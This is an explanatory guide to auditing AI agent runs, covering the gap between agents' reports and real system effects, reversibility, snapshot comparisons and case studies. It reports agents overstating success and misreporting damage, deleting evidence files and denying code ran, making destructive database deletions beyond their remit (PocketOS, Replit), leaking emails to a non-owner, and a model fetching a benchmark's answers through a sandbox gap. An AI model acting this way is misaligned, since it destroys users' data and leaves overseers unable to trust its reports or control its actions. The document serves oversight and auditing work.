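# Auditing an AI agent's run: observed effects, repeatable actions and retained evidence

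## What an auditor needs to know after an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets the model's output act on other systems. A chatbot's output is text for a person to read, but an agent's may be a command that deletes a file, a query that changes a database, or an instruction to pay an invoice. The software around the model, called a harness, passes each request to the outside system and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the model stops or a limit is reached. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

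A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. A tool call is a request to outside software, and a tool response is what the software sends back. The harness usually stores the run as a transcript, which is the sequence of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool responses. When the work ends, the agent normally gives its user a report of what it did.

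In an invented example, a shop's support agent is asked to take customer 4417's new address from her form, put it in the customer database, and email her a confirmation. In three tool calls, the agent reads the form, updates the record, and asks a mail service to send the email. The connection times out before the mail service answers. The agent then reports that it has updated the address and sent the confirmation.

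An auditor of an agent's run needs to find out which effects someone observed, which actions can be repeated without further harm, and what evidence will remain for a later auditor. Suppose a shop's agent was supposed to email a customer. The email may never have been sent, but if the shop sends it again, the customer may get two copies. If the mail service deletes its delivery log before anyone checks it, the auditor may never be able to tell whether the first email was sent.

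### What the agent tried, what came back, and what changed

Accounts of a run tend to mix up the action the agent attempted, the response it received, the effect on the system, and the agent's report. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

People easily miss the difference between a tool's response and its effect. The response is a separate message about the effect, and it can be wrong. A mail service can send an email but lose its connection before confirming, so the agent receives an error for an action that worked. A tool can also return success for an action that did nothing or was applied to the wrong account. A complete transcript therefore contains the attempt, the response and the agent's report, but not the effect itself. An observed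 effect has to come from the affected system's own state or records, such as a query of the customer database or the mail service's delivery log. If the agent read the record back during the run, that is some evidence, but it came through the agent's own tools, so an auditor who can query the database directly should do so.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 435 work reports from real sessions with the conversation and tool records that preceded each one. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a database that was starting up without its tables. The agent added code to create the tables and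 reported that they would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine was discarding every SQL statement because each chunk of text began with a comment, so it created no tables.

Reports also leave things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. The model scored 52.0% when it could read the agent's accumulated reports and 92.7% when it could read the full execution record. The reports often mentioned the relevant event but gave too little detail to answer the question. For example, a report might mention a test without listing the scripts the agent had written or what each one covered.

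Both studies compare the agent's report with the transcript, so neither figure counts errors that entered the transcript when a tool returned a wrong response. An auditor also can't apply a fixed discount to what agents report, because the rate of false reports can vary with the conditions of the run. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments when the experimenters withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system.

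Inspecting the system at the end of the run is better, but it can also mislead. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which a planted file caused unwanted code to run. In 10 of the 62 trials where that happened, the agent had deleted or overwritten the file that would have revealed this by the end, but independent file-system logs still showed the execution. One agent reported that the planted file had never run, although the logs recorded 19 executions. A file's absence at 15:00 does not establish that nothing ran, and an auditor can keep the two claims separate only by recording the source and time of each observation.

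### From the request to a verified outcome

Observing an effect well gives the shop only part of the information it wants. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a survey of agents that act on software, people and machines, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that evaluations mostly measure whether the model chose a plausible action and whether the final state passed a test. Safe delegation also requires everything in between. The agent must interpret the request correctly, the person making the request must have the authority to do so, and the rules in force at that moment must permit each action. The system must then carry the action out as the agent assumed, someone must observe the final state and the important side effects, and a failure must trigger containment or recovery. They add that an agent's fluent explanation does not verify any of these steps.

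In the shop's run, a database query shows whether the address changed, but not whether the form really came from the customer or whether the shop lets an agent change an address without an identity check. Zhu and Cai therefore want evaluators to report four outcomes separately: attempted, technically completed, compliant with policy, and externally verified. The address change could be completed and verified but still break the shop's rules.

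The best time to design the check is before the run. An evaluator can write a postcondition, a statement about the system that must be true if the action succeeded. In this case, the postcondition is that the address field of record 4417 holds the address on the form. A second statement, that the run changed no other customer's address, covers one obvious side effect. It also helps to decide in advance which system to check and where the measurement will come from, because a check can pass on the wrong object. On a website, for instance, the visible page may look right even though the agent has modified somebody else's account. Postconditions work well for database fields, checksums and transaction receipts. A single postcondition can't capture a goal like "make this document accurate", and part of such an audit will depend on human judgement.

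### Read-only, idempotent and reversible

If an auditor finds that an action may not have worked, whether someone can simply repeat it depends on properties that sound similar but are different.

An action is read-only if the caller doesn't intend it to change the system it addresses. Web engineers call such requests "safe", which is somewhat misleading. *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, an entry in MDN's reference for web developers, notes that the server may still log the request or update its statistics. A read can also do harm without changing anything, by exposing private data to a model when the task doesn't require it.

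An idempotent action has the same intended effect whether a system carries it out once or several times. Jena, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, defines idempotence more generally as repeating an action without changing the result after the first time. If *x* is the state of the system and *f* the action, then *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). All read-only actions are idempotent in this sense, and so are many actions that change the state.

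Deletion is the usual example of an idempotent action, because deleting a customer record twice leaves the database in the same state as deleting it once. MDN's *Idempotent* explains that the responses may still differ, since the first request will likely return a success code and the next one "not found". An auditor who saw only the later response could wrongly conclude that the agent had deleted nothing. The first deletion may also have done serious damage, and idempotence means only that repeating it does no more. Whether anyone can recover the record depends on whether a copy exists. An action can also be reversible without being idempotent. A request that adds a row to a table adds another each time it is repeated, but someone who notices the extra row may be able to remove it without trace.

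The equation for idempotence describes repeats with nothing in between, so it may not apply by the time someone audits the run hours later. If a colleague has since corrected a typing error in the customer's address (*g*), repeating the agent's update now produces *f*(*g*(*f*(*x*))), which is the old, misspelt address. The repeat undoes the colleague's correction even though the update is idempotent.

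Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state, the ability to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A delivered email fails the third requirement because the recipient has it, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Their reversibility scale has five classes: no effect; restorable; compensable, where a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost; hard to recover; and irreversible.

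Their experiments also show that an undo can do damage. In all eight trials where someone had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit. Merging the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the merge did not go ahead when they were on the same line. Because an undo has effects of its own, an auditor should record it like any other action.

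Ready-made labels are only a starting point. A co-author of the same study, working mostly from AI-proposed ratings, approved the draft class for 75 of 148 tools and moved 67 of the others to a higher class, meaning they were harder to undo. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could perform the recovery. The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses "idempotent" for actions that do not modify the world, which most engineers would call read-only.

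The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has separate labels for read-only, destructive and idempotent tools. The tool's server supplies these labels as hints. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the software that calls a tool must distrust them unless it trusts the server, and must assume the worst about a tool without labels. An auditor can therefore treat a label as a reason to check something, but not as evidence of what happened.

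### One row per consequential action

All of this fits into a small table, with one row for each action that mattered. The form below is a synthesis of the distinctions above, not a standard. The auditor draws up the rows from the tool calls in the transcript and from the logs of the systems the agent could reach. The agent's report is a poor source for the list, since an action missing from the report would then be missing from the audit. For the shop's run, the table might look like this an hour or so later:

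| Action and target | Response | Observed effect, with source and time | Status | May someone repeat it? | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the change-of-address form of customer 4417 | File contents, 14:02 | File server's access log shows one read at 14:02; checksum at 15:10 matches the one from before the run | Confirmed | Yes, if the agent still has permission to see the form | Audit folder: access log, both checksums |
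| Set the address in customer record 4417 to the one on the form | "1 row updated", 14:03 | Auditor's own query at 15:12 returns the new address; change history shows one change at 14:03 from the agent's account | Confirmed | Yes, if nobody has changed the address since 14:03 | Audit folder: query result, change history with the old address |
| Send a confirmation email to customer 4417 | None; timeout at 14:04 | None established; at 15:20 the auditor still had no access to the mail service's delivery log | Unknown | Not until a complete delivery log shows that no message left | Audit folder: transcript, request to the mail service for its log |

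The file read has its own row, even though it changed nothing, because it gave the model personal data and the address update depended on what the agent found in the file. The old address in the database's change history is worth keeping because nobody could reverse the update without it.

The table should list the outcome of the email as unknown. The agent reported that it had sent the message, and the timeout suggests that it had not, but neither is conclusive. Another attempt would have been much less risky if the invented request had included an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the mail service recognise a repeated request and avoid sending the message twice.

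The remaining status, "confirmed absent", requires a record that would have shown the effect if it had occurred. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) applies this to emails under a rule that each one needs a recorded grant of authority. For one email, the gateway log showed delivery and a complete server log contained no grant, so the email broke the rule. For another, a storage migration had lost the server's log for the relevant hour. No surviving record contained a grant, but the finding was "undecidable" because the lost log might have contained one. Each undecidable finding also includes what the operator should record next time. For the shop, that would be the mail service's own identifier for every message.

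An auditor can fill in such a table only if the developer who builds the agent and the organisation that deploys it have both prepared for the audit. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run. The developer has to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and, where possible, the reasoning that led to them, such as the plans the agent rejected. Users need a way to inspect what the agent did on their behalf. The deployer has to adapt the logging to its setting, connect it to alerts and incident response, and protect it, preferably as a tamper-evident record, in which an auditor can detect later changes. Protection also matters for privacy, because a log of tool calls contains whatever data the agent handled, including in this case a customer's home address. Where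 several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them is best placed to keep their separate logs consistent.

In the shop's case, the outside mail service holds the decisive evidence in its delivery log, because no logging inside the agent would have captured whether the email left that service. As deployer, the shop needed to arrange access to the log before the run and to know how long the mail service keeps it.

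## Production data deleted by coding agents

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The deletion took one request and about nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on a storage volume at the hosting provider Railway. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides had interests to protect, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway was trying to attract customers who work through agents.

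The timeline below also draws on three other sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) gives the date of the deletion. Leib's ABC News article, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), quotes both chief executives. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message about the recovery.

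| When (2026) | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | During a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, the agent ran into mismatched credentials. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms the token and the request |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X | Crane |
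| Saturday 25 April | Rental firms had customers at the counter and no records of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails | Crane |
| Over 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data | Crane |
| Sunday 26 or Monday 27 April | Railway recovered the data | Leib has Sunday; the message in Tom's Hardware bears Monday's date |
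| Tuesday 28 April | Railway published its account. By then it had put a 48-hour delay on deletions through its programming interface (API) | Leib; Abdelwahab |

Cooper and Crane both say that the restoration took 30 minutes, but they count from when they made contact. PocketOS waited about two days from the deletion. Crane's account of the contact is inconsistent. He quotes Cooper's reply to his first alert, but later in the same post complains that Cooper has not responded in public. The disagreement over Sunday and Monday may only reflect different time zones, which is a good reason to include the zone with every time.

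### The credential and the backups

According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab describes a long-lived token with account scope, the broadest of Railway's four levels of access, and points out that a customer could create one restricted to a single project or environment. He concedes that the broad token was the easiest to get.

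Crane and Railway could easily be describing the same token, with Crane giving its purpose and Railway its permissions. They disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Abdelwahab answers Crane's point about environments with his list of token types, but he mentions fine-grained permissions only for third-party apps, so Crane may be right that an ordinary token couldn't be limited to domain changes. Neither account includes the record of the token's creator, creation date and scope, which would show what kind of token PocketOS had.

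The two sides disagree more about the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the deletion destroyed both, and that his newest recoverable copy was three months old. He doesn't say where that copy had been stored. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. He says the agent's request went through an old part of the API that deleted the backup entries along with the volume, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy Railway restored from.

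Crane had good reason to believe the backups were gone. But a dashboard is just another tool response, so on Saturday evening an auditor should have recorded the status of the backups as unknown. The provider's staff can also be unreliable on this question. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API and asked whether any infrastructure backup survived (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee quoted the documentation and replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. This reply described how the API was supposed to behave, and nothing in the thread indicates that anyone looked for an offsite copy.

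Few of the facts about PocketOS come from published records. Railway confirms that an authenticated request deleted a production volume, but its post doesn't include the log entry or the API's response. The only evidence of the database's state after the deletion is Crane's report that three months of reservations and sign-ups were missing from the restored copy. There is stronger evidence for the recovery, because Railway and Crane both say it happened despite their public dispute. But neither gives a row count or explains how anyone combined the recovered data with whatever the rental firms had entered since Saturday. The claim that the agent deleted the volume because it thought only staging used it comes solely from the agent's apology.

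### What the apology is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this reply as a confession, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

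A language model answers such a question by generating text from its context, which by then held the earlier steps of the run, the rules in its prompt, and a question from someone whose database was gone. It has no separate record of the computation that led to the deletion. If the harness kept the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, both the model and an auditor can read it. Otherwise, the reason the model gives is a reconstruction that leans towards admitting fault. For example, the agent quoted at length a rule that prohibits destructive commands in git, a version control system. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, but the agent argued that it was far worse than a destructive git command and counted the rule as broken.

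An agent's answer about its own actions may change if the question is repeated. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model can describe its own capabilities differently each time it receives the same prompt. An auditor who keeps an agent's apology should therefore record the question and the time with it, and file it as the agent's own account.

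In a long Hacker News thread about the case, some commenters defended these explanations. One argued that they match independent analysis of the same behaviour well above chance. Another argued that people also invent reasons for what they did, as experiments on split-brain patients showed. Both points are grounds for using an apology as a list of things to check, but neither makes it good evidence of cause. Searching the transcript for a tool call that fetched Railway's documentation would show whether the agent read it. The prompts show whether anyone asked it to delete something, and Railway's project settings would show whether staging and production shared the volume. The claim that the agent "guessed" is harder to check, and only reasoning written before the request could support it.

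People can repeat claims from an agent's apology as fact if nobody checks them. One commenter in the Hacker News thread stated that PocketOS had shared one volume between staging and production, and criticised the company for it. In Crane's post, that possibility appears only in the apology, as something the agent had failed to check. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* did warn readers that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

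The apology also omits the mode the agent was running in, which could matter more than anything the apology includes. A commenter in the same thread quotes a later post in which Crane says the agent was in Cursor's "plan mode" and not working autonomously. Crane wrote in the original post that plan mode is marketed as restricting an agent to read-only operations until the user approves more. If the quotation is right, either that restriction failed or somebody approved a step, and Crane's statement that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" needs to be re-examined. Cursor's record of modes and approvals could show which happened.

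### The rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a service for building apps by describing them. The agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked the agent to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team.

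The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025), Masad said at the time that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent was therefore wrong about the rollback, though the evidence for this is Lemkin's word and the company's, not a database log. Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", which may or may not mean the same operation, and The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

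In this case the agent overstated the damage, a problem less studied than false reports of success. Its claim might have led a user to abandon data that were still recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the claim.

Rolling back an agent's changes can restore deleted data, but it may also remove the transcript that shows how the data was deleted. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the conversation with the agent and the agent's memory as well as the files and the database. Neon, whose database technology Replit uses for this feature, explains that a rollback resets the agent to what it knew at the checkpoint. In Kiro, another coding tool, restoring a checkpoint discards all later chat, according to its *Checkpoints*. Replit or Kiro may keep copies on their own servers, but exporting the conversation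 before rolling back takes a minute and avoids relying on those copies.

### What to save before a repair

For PocketOS, an auditor would have wanted the following before anyone restored anything:

- The exact request and response, with the full volume identifier, the time, and the provider's log entry. Crane published the request with the token hidden and the identifier cut short, which is sensible on X but too little for an audit.
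- The identity behind the request: which token, who created it and when, and what it permitted on that day. The token should appear by its name or identifier, never by its secret value. If the agent is still running, revoking the token comes first.
- The environment: which services used the volume, what mode the agent was in, who approved what, and the rules files as they stood.
- The state of the backups, both as the dashboard lists them and as the provider finds them in its own storage, with a request to suspend any scheduled deletion.
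- The start and end of each recovery step, who carried it out, which copy they used, and a row count before and after.

Some backup data expires. According to Railway's *Backups*, daily copies last 6 days and weekly copies last 27. Replit lets customers restore a production database to a point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

People under pressure also destroy evidence themselves. *Post mortem* (2025), from the messaging service matrix.org, describes operators who meant to clear away a failed restore on one database server but deleted the primary server's data directory instead. They then sensibly left the database software running. An operating system may keep a deleted file's contents on disk while a program has the file open, so a restart could have finished the deletion. They still had to restore from an offsite backup.

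Repair commands can destroy data by design. In May 2026 a Railway customer reported that Railway's own agent had attached an empty volume during a recovery attempt (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). According to the reply, the 433 MiB of data were still on the volume, and the fault was a damaged write-ahead log, the running record of changes that a database uses to recover from a crash. The reply proposed resetting that log, which could lose the last transactions, and advised making a manual backup first. The customer's plan didn't include backups. Another customer copied the database files before any restart and could then start searching the same kind of log for the lost records (docrocket-mad, 2026, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). If the customer had restarted first, the database might have begun to overwrite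 the log.

A rental firm with customers at the counter shouldn't wait for an auditor before restoring its data, but it can preserve most of the evidence during the repair. One person can export the transcript and ask the provider to hold its logs and backups while another restores service. Restoring to a new volume leaves the damaged one unchanged. If there is nowhere to restore to except the damaged disk, copying it first delays the repair. Copying a few hundred megabytes takes minutes and is nearly always worth the delay. If the copy would take hours and people are being harmed in the meantime, the operators should restore first and write down what they overwrote.

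A database restored in an emergency also collects new data. By Saturday evening, PocketOS's payment service, Stripe, had records of newer customers who were missing from the restored database. That database would also have held the only record of any booking a rental firm entered that day. When Railway recovered the original, somebody had to reconcile the two databases, so they needed the Saturday copy as well.

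## Comparing an agent's report with the state of the system

Reconciling the two PocketOS databases required comparing them, and an auditor can make the same kind of comparison after any run to test whether the agent's report is true. The check can be as small as one query to see whether a postcondition holds, or as large as comparing everything the agent could have changed with its state before the run.

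### How much a postcondition check helps

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) measured the value of letting an agent check the postcondition by having language models do the same task twice. In one run the agent could obtain authoritative evidence of whether the postcondition held, and in the other it couldn't. Both runs used the same model, harness, starting data, backend (the software and stored data behind the tools) and planned fault, so a consistent difference between the reports could only come from access to that evidence.

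The fault was a false tool response, which reported either success when the requested change had not happened or failure when the system was already in the requested state. In the shop example, the database might return "1 row updated" while customer 4417's record still held the old address. Wang determined what had happened from the backend's stored state and the harness's own log, never from the agent's final message. The scoring also had to pass a test on cases with known answers, to rule out a broken detector as the reason for a count of zero errors.

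The paper gives a short argument that a better model can't fully make up for a missing check. Let *h* be a run in which the address changed, *h*′ a run in which it did not, and Γ(*h*) everything the agent can see of run *h* through its tools. If the response is "1 row updated" in both runs, then Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h*′). The agent may guess well, but it has the same grounds for saying "the address is updated" in both runs, and the statement is false in *h*′. Wang applies the argument to the agent's choice of next action, such as whether to repeat a request after a lost response. In a report, however, the agent can avoid the false statement by saying that it has not confirmed the change.

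The rate of incorrect final claims was 0.2778 lower with the check over 144 pairs (95% interval 0.1806 to 0.3750). This is a net improvement in 40 pairs, after subtracting any in which the check made the report worse. A smaller test used actions with several parts, where fewer parts took effect than the response indicated. In that test, the rate was 0.5185 lower over 27 pairs, a net improvement in 14, but the interval was wide (0.2593 to 0.7778).

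The gain depended heavily on the model. It was 0.3542 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 0.4792 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled figure is the average of these three, so it describes none of the models well. The comparison between models is based on only eight groups of tasks, so Wang uses it to interpret the main result and does not count it as confirmed.

The traces show that GPT received the check's evidence and could use it. The result was zero because GPT reported cautiously enough to avoid the false claims even without the check. A model's habits can apparently replace part of what a check does, but not the information it provides. If a model truthfully reports "I could not confirm the update", the shop still has to look up the record.

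GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on false tool responses also does not show that its reports are reliable on other matters. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited during cybersecurity tests. The post quotes GPT-5.6 Sol calling one of its attempts to cheat acceptable and another unacceptable.

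Wang caused the faults deliberately, so the gains apply to runs in which a response is false and don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use. The systems were simulated, and a repeat on a persistent database covered duplicate and unsafe actions but not final claims. The agent made the check itself during the run, which lets it correct its report but doesn't replace the auditor's own query.

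### Reports that held for the wrong system

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found false reports from agents without planting false responses. For two weeks, twenty researchers used six agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and other tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, storage and email account, had access to the chat service Discord, and could run any command on its machine. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

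One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, which belonged to somebody else, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a message. Under pressure, it proposed resetting its whole email set-up, asked for confirmation, and then carried out the reset. It then claimed the password was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The reset had only removed the agent's access to its mail, and the owner had to set up that access again by hand.

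A badly chosen postcondition, such as one requiring that no copy of the message remain on the agent's machine, might well have passed this run. The agent claimed that "the email is deleted", but the message was still in the mailbox at the provider, which the agent had never changed. The postcondition therefore had to specify that mailbox.

On another occasion, a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch whether it became stale. Ash started two background scripts, neither of which had a stopping condition, and announced "Setup Complete!" The scripts did exist, so the report's main fault was omitting that a short chat request had put two permanent processes on the owner's server. A list of running processes, taken after the agent said it had finished, would have shown them.

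When a researcher objected to being named, Ash also told them that "the record is gone". It had removed the names from its memory files, but the conversation was still included in the model's context at each step. Another researcher noticed because Ash could still identify the person. Shapira and colleagues point out that each of the agent's statements was defensible on its own. An auditor can avoid arguing over the word "gone" by listing the places where a copy could be and checking each one.

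The researchers chose their attacks and reported the most telling results, and they say they did not try to estimate failure rates. Their cases show that such reports occur in a realistic setting, with real mail and real files. The cases are more useful for designing checks than for deciding how much to distrust an agent.

### Two snapshots and a list of differences

A postcondition covers only what its author thought of. To find other changes, an evaluator can compare the state of the system before and after the run:

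1. Before the run, the evaluator decides which databases, folders and settings to include, and saves a copy of them. This is the first snapshot.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. The evaluator takes a second snapshot of the same things as soon as the run ends.
4. A program lists every difference between the two: what the run added, what it removed, and each changed value with its old and new contents.
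5. The evaluator sorts the differences. A required change is one that the task asked for. A permitted change is a normal by-product, such as a new "last modified" time. Anything else is unwanted.

If *D* is the set of differences between the two snapshots, *R* the required changes and *P* the permitted ones, the unwanted changes are *D* \ (*R* ∪ *P*), meaning everything in *D* that is in neither *R* nor *P*. The evaluator should still test the postcondition separately on the second snapshot. If the customer's address was already correct before the run, the goal holds even though the required change doesn't appear in *D*.

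Consider a variation on the shop's run, with snapshots at 14:00 and 14:10. The agent reports that it has changed the address of customer 4417. Record 4417 does contain the new address, and no other customer's address has changed, so both of the shop's original postconditions hold. The comparison lists three differences:

| Record and field | At 14:00 | At 14:10 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
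| Customer 4417, address | 8 Mill Lane | 21 Harbour Road | Required |
| Customer 4417, last modified | 3 March | Today, 14:03 | Permitted |
| Customer 4502, newsletter | No | Yes | Unwanted, if the agent did it |

The database's change history shows that the agent's account made the third change just before the address update. The agent had opened record 4502 by mistake and saved it, which reset the newsletter setting to its default. Customer 4502 would now receive marketing emails that she had declined. Nobody at the shop would have thought to write a postcondition about newsletters for a change of address. The comparison caught the error because the evaluator only had to specify in advance which changes were acceptable.

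Two benchmarks from 2024 brought this method to agent testing. AppWorld gives agents simulated everyday apps, then tests the apps' databases, including for changes the task did not call for. In tau-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy, and the benchmark compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced.

Evaluators still use both the method and tau-bench. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the runs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tau-bench's airline tasks. AFT-Bench, which Wang built for the experiment above, scores runs using the final state of the backend and a log of the run. It also accepts a safe refusal as a correct outcome. For example, if the task is to update a record only when nobody else has changed it, an agent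 that finds a change and stops has acted correctly, even though a plain comparison would list the update as missing.

The list of required changes can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The usual score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so they must have averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty half.

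The search started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and language models and then people checked the answers. It was therefore better suited to finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. An evaluator who writes required changes for a real system can also get them wrong, so when a run fails the comparison, the expected result is worth checking along with the agent's work.

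### What two snapshots miss

Sending a message might not change any of the systems being compared. If the shop's agent emails the wrong customer, the customer database stays the same, so an evaluator who wants to count messages has to include the mail service's delivery log from the start.

Reading data doesn't change it, but it can be the most harmful part of a run. Shapira and colleagues describe how a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent he didn't own, to hand over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Comparing the mailbox before and after would have shown every message still in place. Only access logs or the transcript could show who had received the contents.

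Snapshots also miss a change that somebody reverses before the second snapshot. Suppose an agent deletes a table of orders at 14:04 and restores it at 14:06. Both snapshots contain the same table, but a customer who tried to order at 14:05 may have received an error. The planted files that agents deleted in the module shadowing trials were a similar case. Taking snapshots more often catches more of these changes, and logging every write to the database catches all those made through the database.

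Other people's changes cause the opposite problem, because they appear in the comparison although the agent didn't make them. Customer 4502 could have signed up for the newsletter herself at 14:05. Benchmarks avoid this by giving each run a private copy of the data. A shop can't close for every run, so it needs a change history that lists the account behind each entry, and the agent needs its own account. If it shares one with the support staff, nobody can tell from the history which changes were the agent's.

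A snapshot of Ash's files would have included the two monitoring scripts but would not have shown that they were running. When an agent can run commands, the evaluator should also compare running processes, scheduled jobs and access permissions, because these can continue to cause changes after the second snapshot.

### A correct result reached the wrong way

Even a perfect comparison of end states doesn't show how the agent got there. Wang uses two scores to separate reaching the goal from acting correctly. The first, *Y*<sub>goal</sub>, is 1 if the final state satisfies the postcondition. The second, *Y*<sub>correct</sub>, is 1 if the task's rules accept the outcome and the record of the run passes a safety test. That test requires the record of the whole run, not just the final state. An agent that rightly refuses to act scores 0 on *Y*<sub>goal</sub> and 1 on *Y*<sub>correct</sub>, while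 one that gets the right result by forbidden means scores 1 and 0.

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American testing firm, reported that a model had produced the right answer without doing the task. The model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string, called a flag. The test used AISI's benchmark software. According to the firm's account, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), the model discovered that it could reach GitHub, a site for sharing code, downloaded the benchmark's files from there, and read the solution. The test environment blocked most of the web but left some sites open, including GitHub, so that the software could fetch updates.

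People disagreed about what to blame. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the environment had a leak but argued that Kimi K3's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. AISI replied that the test environment had been badly set up, and Moonshot declined to comment, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). Robinson (2026), who publishes on electronic evidence, classes the case as a failure of benchmark integrity and network control, not an escape. He also notes that Frontier sells model evaluations.

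Both explanations can be true, since the open site made the shortcut possible and the model took it. To support the claim about guardrails, someone would have to run other models in the same environment and count how many took the shortcut. Whether the model broke a rule also depends on its instructions, so an auditor would need the exact prompt.

The final answer could not reveal any of this, because the flag was correct. A snapshot of the test machine's disk might have shown the downloaded files as unwanted additions, if the evaluator had included the whole disk and the model had not deleted them. The list of commands is better evidence because it shows both the download and the search for the solution. Paganini summarises Frontier's advice to audit the commands and network traffic as well as the score. The auditor can then confirm that the model submitted the correct flag, and separately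 record that its commands contradict the claim that it solved the challenge.

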